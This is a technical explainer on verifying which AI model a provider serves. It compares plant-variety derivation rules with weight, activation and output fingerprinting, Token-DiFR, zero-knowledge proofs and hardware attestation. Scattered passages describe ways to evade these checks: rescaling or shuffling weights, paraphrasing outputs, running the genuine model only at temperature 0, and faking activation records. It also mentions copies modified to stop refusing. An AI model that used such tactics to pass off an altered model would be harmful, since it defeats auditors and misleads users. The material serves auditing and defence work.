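The treaty gives plant variety authorities no role in disputes over derivation, so the owner of the initial variety has to make the case that another variety was derived from it. The International Seed Federation (ISF), an industry body, has set thresholds for several crops for deciding when two varieties are similar enough to call for an explanation.

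For lettuce, the measure is the *Jaccard index*:

J = a / (a + b)

Here a is the number of DNA markers that both varieties have, and b is the number that only one has. ISF (2013) gives the threshold as 0.96. Two lettuces that share 240 markers and differ in 10 would score exactly 0.96. If the score is high, the breeders negotiate, then go to arbitration or court if the talks fail.

ISF's own data show that a high score doesn't prove one variety was derived from another. Among 35 varieties of one lettuce type, 20 of the 595 pairs scored above 0.96. In 18 of those pairs, both varieties came from the same company. The two most similar varieties, which scored 0.9985, were sister lines, so neither was derived from the other.

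ISF (2014) sets two similarity thresholds for maize. The burden of proof shifts to the breeder of the suspected copy at 91%, and 95% is a strong indication of derivation. The breeder can respond with other evidence, including breeding records. ISF raised the thresholds from 82% and 90% because it had adopted a new kind of DNA marker, which gives higher similarity scores for the same pairs of plants. It advises storing a set of reference lines so that experts can recalibrate the thresholds when the technique changes again.

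For cotton, ISF set no genetic threshold and looks at parentage instead. Euroseeds (2024), an association of European seed companies, also wants a separate threshold for each species, and warns against setting any so low that breeders can establish derivation too easily.

### Danziger v Astée

In one Dutch case, the genetic evidence conflicted with the visible evidence. The breeder Danziger owned Million Stars, a variety of *Gypsophila*, the small white flower that florists add to bouquets. Danziger told growers that Blancanieves, a variety bred by its competitor Astée Flowers, was essentially derived from Million Stars, and Astée sued to stop these statements.

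Overdijk (2013), a lawyer who acted in the case, summarises the evidence in *Essentially Derived Varieties*. Danziger's DNA tests gave Jaccard scores of 0.944 and 0.937, while Astée's test gave 0.822. In the official growing trial, the two varieties differed in 17 of 21 characteristics. Danziger argued that a single step in the breeding of Blancanieves, which multiplied the plant's sets of chromosomes, had caused all or most of these differences.

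The Court of Appeal in The Hague ruled for Astée in 2009. It found that 230 to 260 markers were too few to represent the genome reliably. It also held that a derived variety may differ from the initial one in only one or a few inherited characteristics. These two varieties differed in 17, nine of which concerned the form of the plant and its flowers, which largely determines the value of a cut flower. UPOV's 2023 notes reject such a limit on the number of differences, so Danziger's argument about chromosomes might have a better chance today, but Danziger would still have to overcome the court's doubts about the DNA tests.

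### Comparing weights

A model's weights are its closest equivalent of a genome. Training starts from random numbers, so two models that begin separately end up with very different weights, even if they learn from the same text. A fine-tuned copy usually stays close to its parent's weights. Convergence is therefore much less of a problem for a verifier who has both sets of weights than for plant breeders.

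Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of ways to detect copied models, describe a simple method called the Parameter Distribution Fingerprint (PDF). A language model has dozens of layers, and each layer contains several large tables of weights, called attention matrices, that control how information passes between tokens. The verifier calculates the standard deviation of the weights in one such matrix in every layer, then does the same for the other model. The correlation between the two lists is

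r = Σ_l (s_l − s̄)(t_l − t̄) / √(Σ_l (s_l − s̄)² × Σ_l (t_l − t̄)²)

Here s_l and t_l are the standard deviations in layer l of the two models, and s̄ and t̄ are their averages over all layers. The table shows an invented example with four layers.

| Layer | Evaluated model | Suspected copy | Unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.027 |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
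| 4 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.029 |
| Correlation with evaluated model | | 0.99 | −0.21 |

Somebody who wants to hide a copy can distort this measure. In many models, doubling every number in one attention matrix and halving every number in the matrix paired with it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, because the model only uses the product of the two. But both standard deviations change, so doing this in only some layers distorts the list. A method called HuRef avoids the problem by comparing combinations of matrices that such changes don't affect.

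A correlation also doesn't show how likely a false accusation is. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents a test that gives an exact p-value, using the same logic as the permutation test in model equality testing. Each layer contains many *hidden units*, small components that each compute one number, and their order is arbitrary. If the developer had numbered them differently before training, training would have produced the same model with its units rearranged. The verifier therefore makes many copies of the evaluated model with the units in different orders, and measures how similar the original and each copy are to the suspect. If the suspect started from separate random weights, the original order is no more likely than any other to give the best match. If the suspect is a fine-tuned copy, the original order should match much better than the rest.

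Suppose a layer has three units with one weight each, and the weights are 2, −1 and 4 in the evaluated model and 2.1, −0.9 and 3.8 in the suspect model. The evaluated model's units can be arranged in six orders, and the original order matches the suspect model most closely, so the p-value is 1/6. Real layers have thousands of units, so a verifier who makes 999 rearranged copies can get a p-value as low as 0.001. The result is valid whatever text the two models were trained on, and the test still works after long fine-tuning.

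Shuffling the units of a stolen copy defeats this version of the test without changing how the copy behaves. The researchers therefore designed a second test, which first pairs up units that respond alike in the two models. Its p-values aren't exact, but in experiments they behaved as if they were. The test can also show which parts of two models have a common origin. *AWM* also uses a standard matching algorithm, and its method is meant to recognise descendants even after extensive further training or *pruning*, the removal of some weights.

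### Comparing activations and outputs

A verifier who can run both models can also compare their *activations*, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes text. The REEF method runs both models on the same texts and checks whether texts that produce similar activations in one model also do so in the other.

When only outputs are available, one way to test whether a model descends from the evaluated model is to ask it a question that only models related to the evaluated one should answer in a particular way. TRAP, for example, searches for a string of odd characters that makes the evaluated model reply to a prompt with a chosen number. A descendant given the same prompt and string may reply with the same number.

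Shao and colleagues compared eight methods on LeaFBench, a benchmark of 149 models and configurations from seven families, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral. The table gives the AUC of six of these methods for separating descendants of a source model from unrelated models.

| Method | What it compares | Fine-tuned | Quantized | Merged | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | weights | 0.981 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
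| HuRef | weights | 0.984 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| REEF | activations | 0.843 | 0.851 | 0.936 | 0.843 |
| TRAP | outputs | 0.619 | 0.743 | 0.670 | 0.567 |
| Model equality testing | outputs | 0.505 | 0.589 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| LLMmap | outputs | 0.535 | 0.551 | 0.579 | 0.515 |

The methods that compare weights were nearly perfect, and their only errors involved one small model, TinyLlama. However, the benchmark has only seven to nine models each for quantization, merging and distillation. On a test set of four models, these methods took less than a minute, while TRAP took about three hours.

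The output methods did little better than guessing on many of the altered models. Model equality testing could not be expected to do well, because it is designed to detect any change in a model's answers, and fine-tuning changes them. Verification should work somewhat better for chatbots than the table suggests, since TRAP's overall AUC was between 0.78 and 0.89 when the source model had been trained to follow instructions, as most evaluated models are. But at a threshold that falsely accuses only 1% of unrelated models, TRAP identifies 23% of descendants and model equality testing 36%, compared with 99% for PDF. Copiers can lower these rates further, for instance by having another model paraphrase the answers.

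In *Reading Between the Lines*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2025) suggest that the gap arises because many different weights can produce the same output, so the output reveals little about the weights. They argue that how the output changes after a small change to the input reveals more, and prove this approximately for a single simplified unit. Their method, ZeroPrint, replaces words in a prompt with close synonyms and records how the meaning of the answer shifts. It outperformed earlier output-based methods on LeaFBench.

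A developer who still has the training data can check whether a suspect model's predictions reflect the order in which that data was used. Models tend to remember text seen late in training better than text seen early, and developers usually shuffle their data at random. If a suspect model tends to assign higher probability to passages that came later in the developer's random order, it probably descends from the developer's model, because the predictions of a separately trained model would be unrelated to that order. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) turns this into an exact test. The test needs either a large amount of text generated by the suspect model or several retrained models for comparison, and an outsider can run it only if the developer discloses at least part of the order.

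Even a perfect similarity score doesn't show which model a copy was made from. LeaFBench lists each altered model by family, without recording which member of the family it came from. Suppose the evaluated model is Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1, and a host serves a chatbot that another company built from Meta's untuned base model. Their weights will be very similar because both came from the same base model, but neither was made from the other, as with the two lettuces that scored 0.9985. An auditor who also has the base model can subtract its weights from those of both models and check whether the served model contains the changes that Meta made for its chat version.

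### Fine-tuning, merging and distillation

Fine-tuning and quantizing a model resemble deriving a plant variety from a single parent. A fine-tuned model would count as predominantly derived under UPOV's reasoning, no matter how many of its answers had changed. UPOV's treatment of chains of derivation also fits, since a quantized copy of a fine-tuned Llama still descends from Llama.

Merging resembles crossing, though not closely. A plant inherits each copy of a gene from one parent or the other, while a merge often averages the parents' weights:

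w = αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂

With α at 0.9, the merged model stays close to one parent's weights. Averaging usually works only when both parents come from the same base model, so many merges combine closely related models. This probably helps explain why the weight methods identified the merged models in LeaFBench so easily.

Distillation fits neither pattern. A developer trains a *student* model to imitate the answers of a *teacher*, so the student acquires the teacher's behaviour but not its weights. Under UPOV's rules, a plant with another's appearance but not its genome would not be essentially derived. LeaFBench classifies each distilled model by the student's starting weights. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, for example, learned from the answers of DeepSeek-R1 but counts as a descendant of Qwen2.5-14B. The weight methods' perfect scores for distillation therefore mean that they identified the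 student's starting model, and they could not have identified the teacher. An output method might detect the teacher's influence, but a verifier could then mistake the student for an altered copy of the teacher.

### What descent means for an earlier evaluation

Proof that a model descends from an evaluated one doesn't show that it is equally safe. In LeaFBench, the descendants of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B include copies modified to stop refusing harmful requests. PDF and HuRef separated both models' descendants, including these copies, from unrelated models with an AUC of 1.000. An auditor who concluded from this result that the modified copies still refuse harmful requests would be wrong.

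Further training on a small set of examples, or a direct edit to the weights, can remove a model's refusals. The model's other behaviour may barely change, as with the refusal-free copy of Qwen3.5-27B that Lu and colleagues tested. Other safeguards can fail in the same way. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that training models to expand plot summaries into full text, an ordinary commercial writing task, bypassed protections against reciting copyrighted books.

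Knowing the parent can still help an auditor decide what to test first. If the original had a dangerous ability, the copy probably has it too, because light fine-tuning rarely erases what a model has learned. A finding that the original lacked the ability is less likely to hold for the copy. LeaFBench's Qwen2.5-7B family includes versions that the developer trained further in mathematics and programming, and similar training could add a dangerous skill. Refusal rates need retesting either way.

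An auditor who has only outputs can treat a match as a reason to ask the provider for an explanation, which is how ISF uses its lower maize threshold. The provider could then show its training records or let the auditor compare the weights, but the auditor would still need evidence that those weights are the ones on the provider's servers.

UPOV separates the question of a variety's descent from the examination of the plant. An essentially derived variety must pass its own tests for distinctness, uniformity and stability before its breeder can obtain rights to it, and it should have a different name from the initial variety. If hosts followed the same rule for altered models, a customer who requested the evaluated model by name would not receive an unevaluated fine-tuned copy.

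## Checking single outputs against the stated weights

An auditor who holds the evaluated weights can also check individual answers by running the evaluated model on a request the provider has already answered and comparing the results. Rounding differences complicate the comparison because they can change an answer even at temperature 0.

### Why the same weights give different answers

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long addition depends on the order of the steps. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits, and a token's raw score is the sum of 9 and four contributions of 0.004. If the machine starts with 9 and adds the small numbers one at a time, the total stays at 9.00 because it rounds 9.004 down at every step. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.016, and the total rounds to 9.02.

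Suppose a user asks the model to suggest a weekend trip from London. The score above belongs to "Bath", and "York" scores 9.01. The model answers "York" or "Bath" depending on the order of addition. It writes every later word to fit the first, so the rest of the answer describes either a medieval cathedral or Roman baths.

A graphics processor (GPU) divides each long addition among many small units. How it does so depends on the type of GPU, the software and the *batch*, the group of requests that it processes together. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the provider is. In *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, other users' requests can also change which sub-networks a token uses.

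*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) measured how often changing only the batch changes a token at temperature 0. Across five open models and three sets of problems, between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens changed, counting only up to the point where two runs first differed. The rate for Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems was 0.48%. At that rate, if every token were equally likely to change, half of all answers would diverge by about the 144th token.

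### Token-DiFR

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, avoid this problem by checking each token separately, given the text that the provider actually returned before it. Their main method, Token-DiFR, also works when the provider samples at random, because it repeats the provider's random draws. Much serving software draws a token by adding a random number to every token's raw score and taking the highest total:

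t = argmax_i (z_i + T × g_i)

Here z_i is token i's raw score, T is the temperature, and g_i is a random number from a Gumbel distribution, which gives each token the correct probability of being chosen. Anyone with the seed and the sampling code can regenerate these random numbers. The check has five steps.

1. The customer sends a request with a chosen seed and keeps the answer.
2. The verifier feeds the request and the whole answer to the reference model, which computes the raw scores at every position in one pass.
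3. At each position, the verifier regenerates the random numbers and finds the token that the reference model would have chosen.
4. The verifier subtracts the total of the token that the provider returned from the total of the reference model's choice. The difference is zero if the tokens are the same.
5. The verifier averages these differences over many tokens, capping the largest, and compares the average with that of honest services.

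The table shows one position at temperature 1.

| Token | Raw score | Random number | Total | Divergence if returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| York | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Bath | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Oxford | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

Rounding can easily explain a divergence of 0.01 but is unlikely to explain one of 1.8. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B with the stated weights on different GPUs and software, only about one token in 1,000 diverged by more than 0.15. When they used 4-bit weights instead, at least one in 100 diverged by more than 1.

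The next table gives Token-DiFR's AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. The 8-bit cache uses less memory to store the model's intermediate results for earlier text.

| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Wrong seed | Temperature 1.1, not 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 1.000 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 1.000 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 1.000 | 0.624 |
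| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

The 300-token result for 4-bit weights is slightly weaker than it looks. When the researchers counted only thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest samples, the AUC fell to 0.977 and reached 1.000 only with 1,000 tokens. They also drew the tokens at random from many answers, so a single 300-token answer may be weaker evidence than the 300 tokens reported in the table.

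The small change in temperature was hard to detect because honest runs of this model already varied across GPUs. When the verifier used the same GPU type and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. Hugging Face's implementation of Qwen3-30B-A3B, though honest, diverged about as much as the 8-bit cache did, and the researchers left it out of their honest baseline. Somebody has to decide which differences to allow, as with CertClaim's list of configurations.

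Fixing the seed also makes cheating harder. A simpler check measures the average probability that the reference model assigns to the provider's tokens. A provider can defeat it by serving a 4-bit copy at a slightly lower temperature, which brings the average back to normal. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this attack, the simpler check did little better than guessing, but Token-DiFR still detected the copy.

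### What the provider has to supply

Token-DiFR requires no extra computation from the provider, but the provider must let customers set the seed and disclose how its software samples tokens. The verifier also needs the exact text the model received, including any hidden system prompt. Karvonen and colleagues did not test the method with *speculative decoding*, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject. They expect a verifier could check such a service if the provider recorded how it chose each token.

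At temperature 0 there are no random draws to repeat, so anyone with the public weights can run the check without the provider's help. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked about 500,000 tokens from each of five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference. Silicon Flow's looked like those of an 8-bit model, which it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, but the last two were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their divergence.

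A dishonest host could pass these checks by running the genuine model only for requests at temperature 0. Few chatbots use that setting, so checking ordinary traffic requires the sampling seed.

### Comparing internal activations

The provider's model and the reference model produce the same token more than 95% of the time, even after many alterations, and these matching tokens carry little information. A provider can reveal more by sending a record of its model's activations along with the answer. The verifier then runs the reference model on the same text and compares its activations with the record.

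In *TopLoc*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) store the positions and values of 128 of the largest activations from the model's last hidden layer as a compressed fingerprint. According to the conference version of the paper, *TOPLOC*, the method detected every altered model, prompt and precision in their tests, with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues, however, found that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models fails to detect small changes such as quantization. They found that the fingerprints can reveal these changes if the verifier sets a suitable threshold for each model.

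Their own version, Activation-DiFR, mixes all the activations together. The provider and verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random table P, which turns thousands of activations into a few numbers. If a and â are the provider's and verifier's activations, the distance between them is

d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖

This random mixing roughly preserves distances, so the verifier needs only a few numbers to detect that the activations differ. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, or from four if at most 1% of honest samples could be flagged. It also needed less data than TOPLOC. The table shows how many bytes per token the provider had to send for the verifier to detect an 8-bit cache with an AUC of at least 0.999 and at most 1% false alarms.

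| Model and hardware | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, same GPU type | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, different GPU types | 7.25 | 32 |

Neither method checks which model wrote the text. A provider could have a cheap model write the answer, run the genuine model over it, and send the resulting activations. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this removes the financial reason to cheat, because the provider still has to run the genuine model. But they estimate that a model processes finished text three to five times faster than it writes new text. If the cheap model costs a tenth as much as the genuine one, the provider would still cut its costs by more than half.

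Activation records would also miss errors in sampling. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed a bug that had gone unnoticed for weeks. It prevented the company's software from choosing the most likely tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in answers to English questions. The activations would have looked normal. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend using Activation-DiFR together with Token-DiFR, which also checks the choice of token.

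### Making the computation repeatable

A provider can instead remove the rounding differences. *Batch-invariant* software adds numbers in the same order however many requests the GPU is processing. If the verifier uses the same weights, software and type of GPU, its answers should match the provider's exactly, so a single different token shows that something changed. An exact behavioural hash, which rounding noise makes almost useless on ordinary services, would also become practical.

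Batch-invariant software reduces speed because it uses slower arithmetic at every step. Another system, LLM-42, keeps the fast arithmetic but recomputes every token in a repeatable way and corrects any that differ. Chu and colleagues designed MarginGate to recompute only the risky tokens. After each step, it compares the raw scores of the two leading tokens and, if the gap is below a threshold, repeats the step with the slower method. If this gives a different token, MarginGate uses that token and replaces the intermediate results it had stored for the step.

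In tests, MarginGate made every answer from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B repeatable while recomputing 18.6% and 15.1% of tokens, respectively. This cut the delay that LLM-42 adds by about half. A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 needed 49.5% of its tokens recomputed because it has many more near ties.

The researchers set the threshold for each model by experiment, so their perfect scores don't guarantee that every future answer will be repeatable. For the distilled model, about a tenth of the changed tokens were not among the top 50 candidates in the other run, which suggests that a near tie between the top two is not the only sign that a token might change. A provider with several types of GPU would also have to tell the verifier which type produced each answer, and a verifier without that type would need a statistical method such as Token-DiFR.

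### Zero-knowledge proofs

All these checks require someone other than the provider to have the weights. A *zero-knowledge proof* removes that requirement. The provider publishes a *commitment*, a short code computed from the weights that, like a hash, ties the provider to one set of them. It can then attach to each answer a proof that the committed weights produced it, without revealing anything else about the weights.

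Running a model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and checking a multiplication can be much easier than doing it. Suppose the provider says that the product of tables A and B is C. The verifier can choose a random list of numbers r and test whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes far less work than multiplying A by B, and if the random numbers come from a large enough range, a wrong C almost never passes. Real proof systems apply similar random tests to every step, including the rounding, and they also hide the tables. They generate the random numbers by hashing the proof, so the provider cannot choose them and the verifier doesn't have to take part.

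Such proofs used to be very slow. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the 2024 system zkLLM took 986 seconds to commit to the weights of Llama 2 13B, then 803 seconds to prove one pass through the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds for the smaller Llama 2 7B.

Two systems from November 2026 handle much larger jobs. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the firm StarkWare. FlashProve proves that answers came from Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours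 for 1,000 tokens. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system for Qwen2.5-32B, which uses all of its 32 billion weights for every token.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Text in one proof | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Proving time on one GPU | about 9 seconds per request, in batches of 24 | 92.5 seconds |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
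| Size of proof | 18.8 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check on an ordinary processor | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | yes | no |

FlashProve's figures come mostly from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

The two systems also prove different things. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof covers only one token by default, the most likely next one. An optional setting checks every token of an answer, but against a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and it accepts answers that the provider has cut short. Sable proves every token, the random sampling and where the answer stops. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and roughly 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct them all, so Solberg intends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

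Sable and FlashProve both prove the output of a converted model rather than the original, because their proofs need exact whole-number arithmetic. At temperature 0, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version of Maverick differs from the 16-bit model at 6.8% to 9.4% of positions. On two later Qwen models, Sable's conversion changed scores on general knowledge and school mathematics tests by less than two percentage points, but neither test measures refusals. A safety evaluation of the original therefore doesn't automatically cover the converted model, and the proof applies to what customers receive only if the provider serves the converted model.

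*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove answers produced by ordinary serving software, which runs with its usual arithmetic and random sampling. So far, Song has produced a proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights, which took 450 seconds. Part of the argument that the proof hides the weights is unfinished.

### Closed models and unchecked answers

Outsiders can't run Token-DiFR on closed models such as Claude or GPT-6, but an independent body that holds the evaluated checkpoint could run it for them. Providers would send it a sample of requests, answers, seeds and system prompts, and it would report only whether the answers matched the checkpoint. This would require customers to trust the body with their conversations and the developer to trust it with the weights.

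Zero-knowledge proofs could make this body unnecessary, but a provider could still commit to one set of weights and let the auditor test another. To prevent this, the auditor should ask for proofs of some answers during the safety tests and record the commitment in the report. A FlashProve commitment covers about 16 million requests, so a service with a million requests a day would need a new one after about 16 days. The auditor would then need evidence that the old and new commitments are to the same weights.

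A valid proof or a match on one answer also gives no evidence about the provider's other answers. Proving every answer would cost 72 to 94 times as much as running the model, which is too expensive for a large service. Proving one in 1,000 would add about 7% to 9% to the computing bill. As with volunteers' records, the verifier would have to choose those answers at random after customers had received them.

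## Attesting the loaded version in hardware

Rerunning a model or proving its arithmetic verifies one answer at a time. Some processors can instead sign evidence of what a machine has loaded, which covers every answer the machine gives until somebody restarts or alters it. They use a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), an area of the processor and its memory that the machine's operator should not be able to read or change. The processor holds a secret key from its manufacturer and uses it to sign an *attestation*, a report of the software that started inside the TEE. *Remote attestation* means requesting and checking this report over a network.

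Early TEEs had little memory and needed specially written software. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that newer *confidential virtual machines* can run ordinary programs. Some GPUs, including NVIDIA's H100, can also sign reports about their own firmware and settings.

### From evaluation day to a user's request

A complete check has five steps.

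1. During the evaluation, the auditor hashes the weights and the software that runs them, and publishes the hashes with the results.
2. The provider starts a TEE with the same software. The processor hashes the firmware, operating system, settings and programs as they load. These hashes are called *measurements*.
3. The TEE creates two linked encryption keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key, which stays inside the TEE, can decrypt it.
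4. The customer's software, or *client*, sends a random number. The processor signs a report containing the measurements, the public key and that number.
5. The client checks the manufacturer's signature and the random number, and compares the measurements with the auditor's hashes. If everything matches, it encrypts the customer's request with the public key.

Including the public key prevents the provider from showing a genuine report from one machine and sending the customer's requests to another, because the other machine could not decrypt them.

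The random number shows that the report is new. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a system whose reports originally contained neither a timestamp nor a random number from the client. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its report and keys and reused them indefinitely.

The weights need an extra step because they usually load from disk after the processor has taken its measurements. The hosting company Tinfoil (2026) deals with this by using a *Merkle tree*, which reduces a large file to one short hash. The software splits the file into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes groups of those hashes, and continues until only one is left. For four blocks with hashes h₁ to h₄, combined in pairs, the result is

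root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

H is the hash function. Changing any block changes the root. Tinfoil uses 4-kilobyte blocks and combines 128 hashes at a time. A 140-gigabyte model has about 34 million blocks, but checking any one of them against the root takes about five hash calculations.

Tinfoil puts the root hash in the operating system's startup settings, which the processor measures. As the model loads, a part of Linux called dm-verity checks every block and returns an error if one doesn't match. The signed report therefore commits the machine to one set of weights before it loads them.

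Suppose an auditor evaluates a medical chatbot in March and the provider launches it in May. The table shows the chatbot through two updates, with invented hashes.

| Date | Event | Weights | Software | Client's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Auditor completes the evaluation | 7c1e… | 40ab… | |
| 1 May | Provider launches the chatbot | 7c1e… | 40ab… | Connects |
| 10 June | Provider fixes a bug in the serving software | 7c1e… | e952… | Refuses until the auditor approves the new software |
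| 1 July | Provider retrains the model | b03d… | e952… | Refuses until the auditor evaluates the new weights |

On 2 May, a pharmacist asks the chatbot whether two drugs are safe together. The pharmacist's client requests a report, finds both hashes on the auditor's list and sends the encrypted question. On 11 June, the weights are the same but the code has changed, so the client refuses to connect. The auditor reads the changed code, repeats a few tests and adds e952… to the list, and the client connects again. After the July retraining, the auditor has to re-evaluate the model itself.

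### Attestable Audits

The auditor in this example needs access to the weights, which a developer may not want to provide. The auditor may also want to keep the test questions secret. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) proposes running the audit inside a TEE, so that neither side has to show its material to the other.

The protocol has three stages. First, the auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and questions. The developer and the auditor then each check the TEE's attestation. After that, the developer sends the encrypted model to the TEE, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.

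In the optional preparation stage, a TEE quantizes the developer's model and signs the hashes of the original and quantized versions. The signed hashes show that the quantized version came from the original without revealing either.

In the audit stage, a TEE runs the test on the model inside a sandbox, which stops the test code or the model's code from interfering with the measurements. The TEE releases one overall score and a signed statement linking that score to the hashes of the model, test code and questions. The statement goes into a public log.

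In the last stage, a new TEE downloads the statement from the log, loads the model and stops if the model's hash doesn't match. A user who sends a prompt gets an answer and a signed statement that links the prompt, answer, model and audit score. If the answer is harmful, the user can show the regulator this signed statement as evidence that the audited model produced the answer.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE without a GPU. They used 4-bit weights because of memory limits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge (MMLU), summaries and toxic conversations.

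| | TEE | Same number of processor cores, no TEE | GPU, no TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper gives the TEE's cost as 21.7 times the GPU's, but this figure matches the setup without a TEE. By the prices in the table, the TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. An evaluation that generated a million tokens would take more than six days in the TEE and less than an hour and a half on the GPU. Most of the difference comes from running the model without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with a suitable GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU inference.

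The preparation stage also weakens the link between the audit and the public service, because it lets a developer audit the 4-bit copy and serve the original, on the assumption that their scores would be close. The prototype's toxicity rates only weakly support that assumption. They were 2.4% and 2.6% of 500 answers, or 12 and 13 answers, which is too few to detect a modest difference.

### Property attestation and signed claims

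Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, extend the idea to GPUs and to more steps in a model's life, including training, fine-tuning and quantization. For each step, a TEE signs the hashes of what went in and what came out. They call this *property attestation*, because it supports a claim about the model, such as its score on a test, as well as identifying the software. Leaving out a few details, the statements for an evaluation and a single answer cover

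score = Eval(M, D), with hashes of M, D and the score

r = M(q), with hashes of M, q and r

Here M is the model, D the set of test questions, q a user's prompt and r the answer. If both statements contain the same hash of M, the answer came from the evaluated weights.

A large dataset may stay on disk, where the machine's operator could alter it during the test. The system therefore hashes each record as it reads it. Programs often read records in random order, so the system multiplies the hashes together, because multiplication gives the same result in any order:

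dataset hash = Π_i h(d_i, i) mod q

Here d_i is record i, and q is now a very large prime number. If three records had hashes of 3, 5 and 7 and q were 11, the product would be 105 and the dataset hash would be 6, in whatever order the hashes were multiplied. Each hash is also computed from the record's number, so swapping two records on the disk changes the result.

The table shows how long several operations took for Llama 3.1 8B on a machine with an Intel processor and an H100. Both columns include the overhead of running inside a TEE.

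| Operation | Without property attestation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU test, questions in memory | 464 seconds | 476 seconds |
| MMLU test, questions on disk | 468 seconds | 527 seconds |
| Quantizing the model | 774 seconds | 813 seconds |
| One answer | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds |
| A session of 50 prompts | 227 seconds | 256 seconds |

Attesting one answer is slow because the system first hashes all the weights, which takes about 27 seconds. A session needs only one such hash. Duddu's *Towards Verifiable ML Properties using Trusted Hardware* describes a faster method in which the TEE attests to a signing key once and then uses that key to sign each answer. This reduces the overhead to between 0.17% and 1.17%.

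Developers can also sign claims about a model file without using a TEE. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes attaching signed records to the file's hash, covering, for example, its training data, security scans and test results. Before a company deploys the model, an automated gate would check the records and accept the file, block it or hold it for review. The paper has no experimental results.

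A signature shows who made a claim about a file and that nobody has changed the file since, but not that a provider is running it. Tinfoil points out that a malicious operator could change the disk after the signature check, so its system checks every block as the model loads.

### What the attested services measure

Tinfoil and Cohere both sell access to models inside TEEs, but their technical documents list different measurements.

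| Layer | Tinfoil | Cohere |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system and startup settings | Measured | Measured |
| Software that runs the model | Measured | Measured |
| GPU firmware and driver | Not described | Measured |
| Model weights | Measured through the root hash | Not listed |

For a model with public weights, anyone can download the files, compute Tinfoil's root hash and compare it with the one in the attestation. If a customer deploys a private model, its users can check whether the hash changes, but they can't tell which model it represents unless someone they trust has evaluated the weights that produce that hash.

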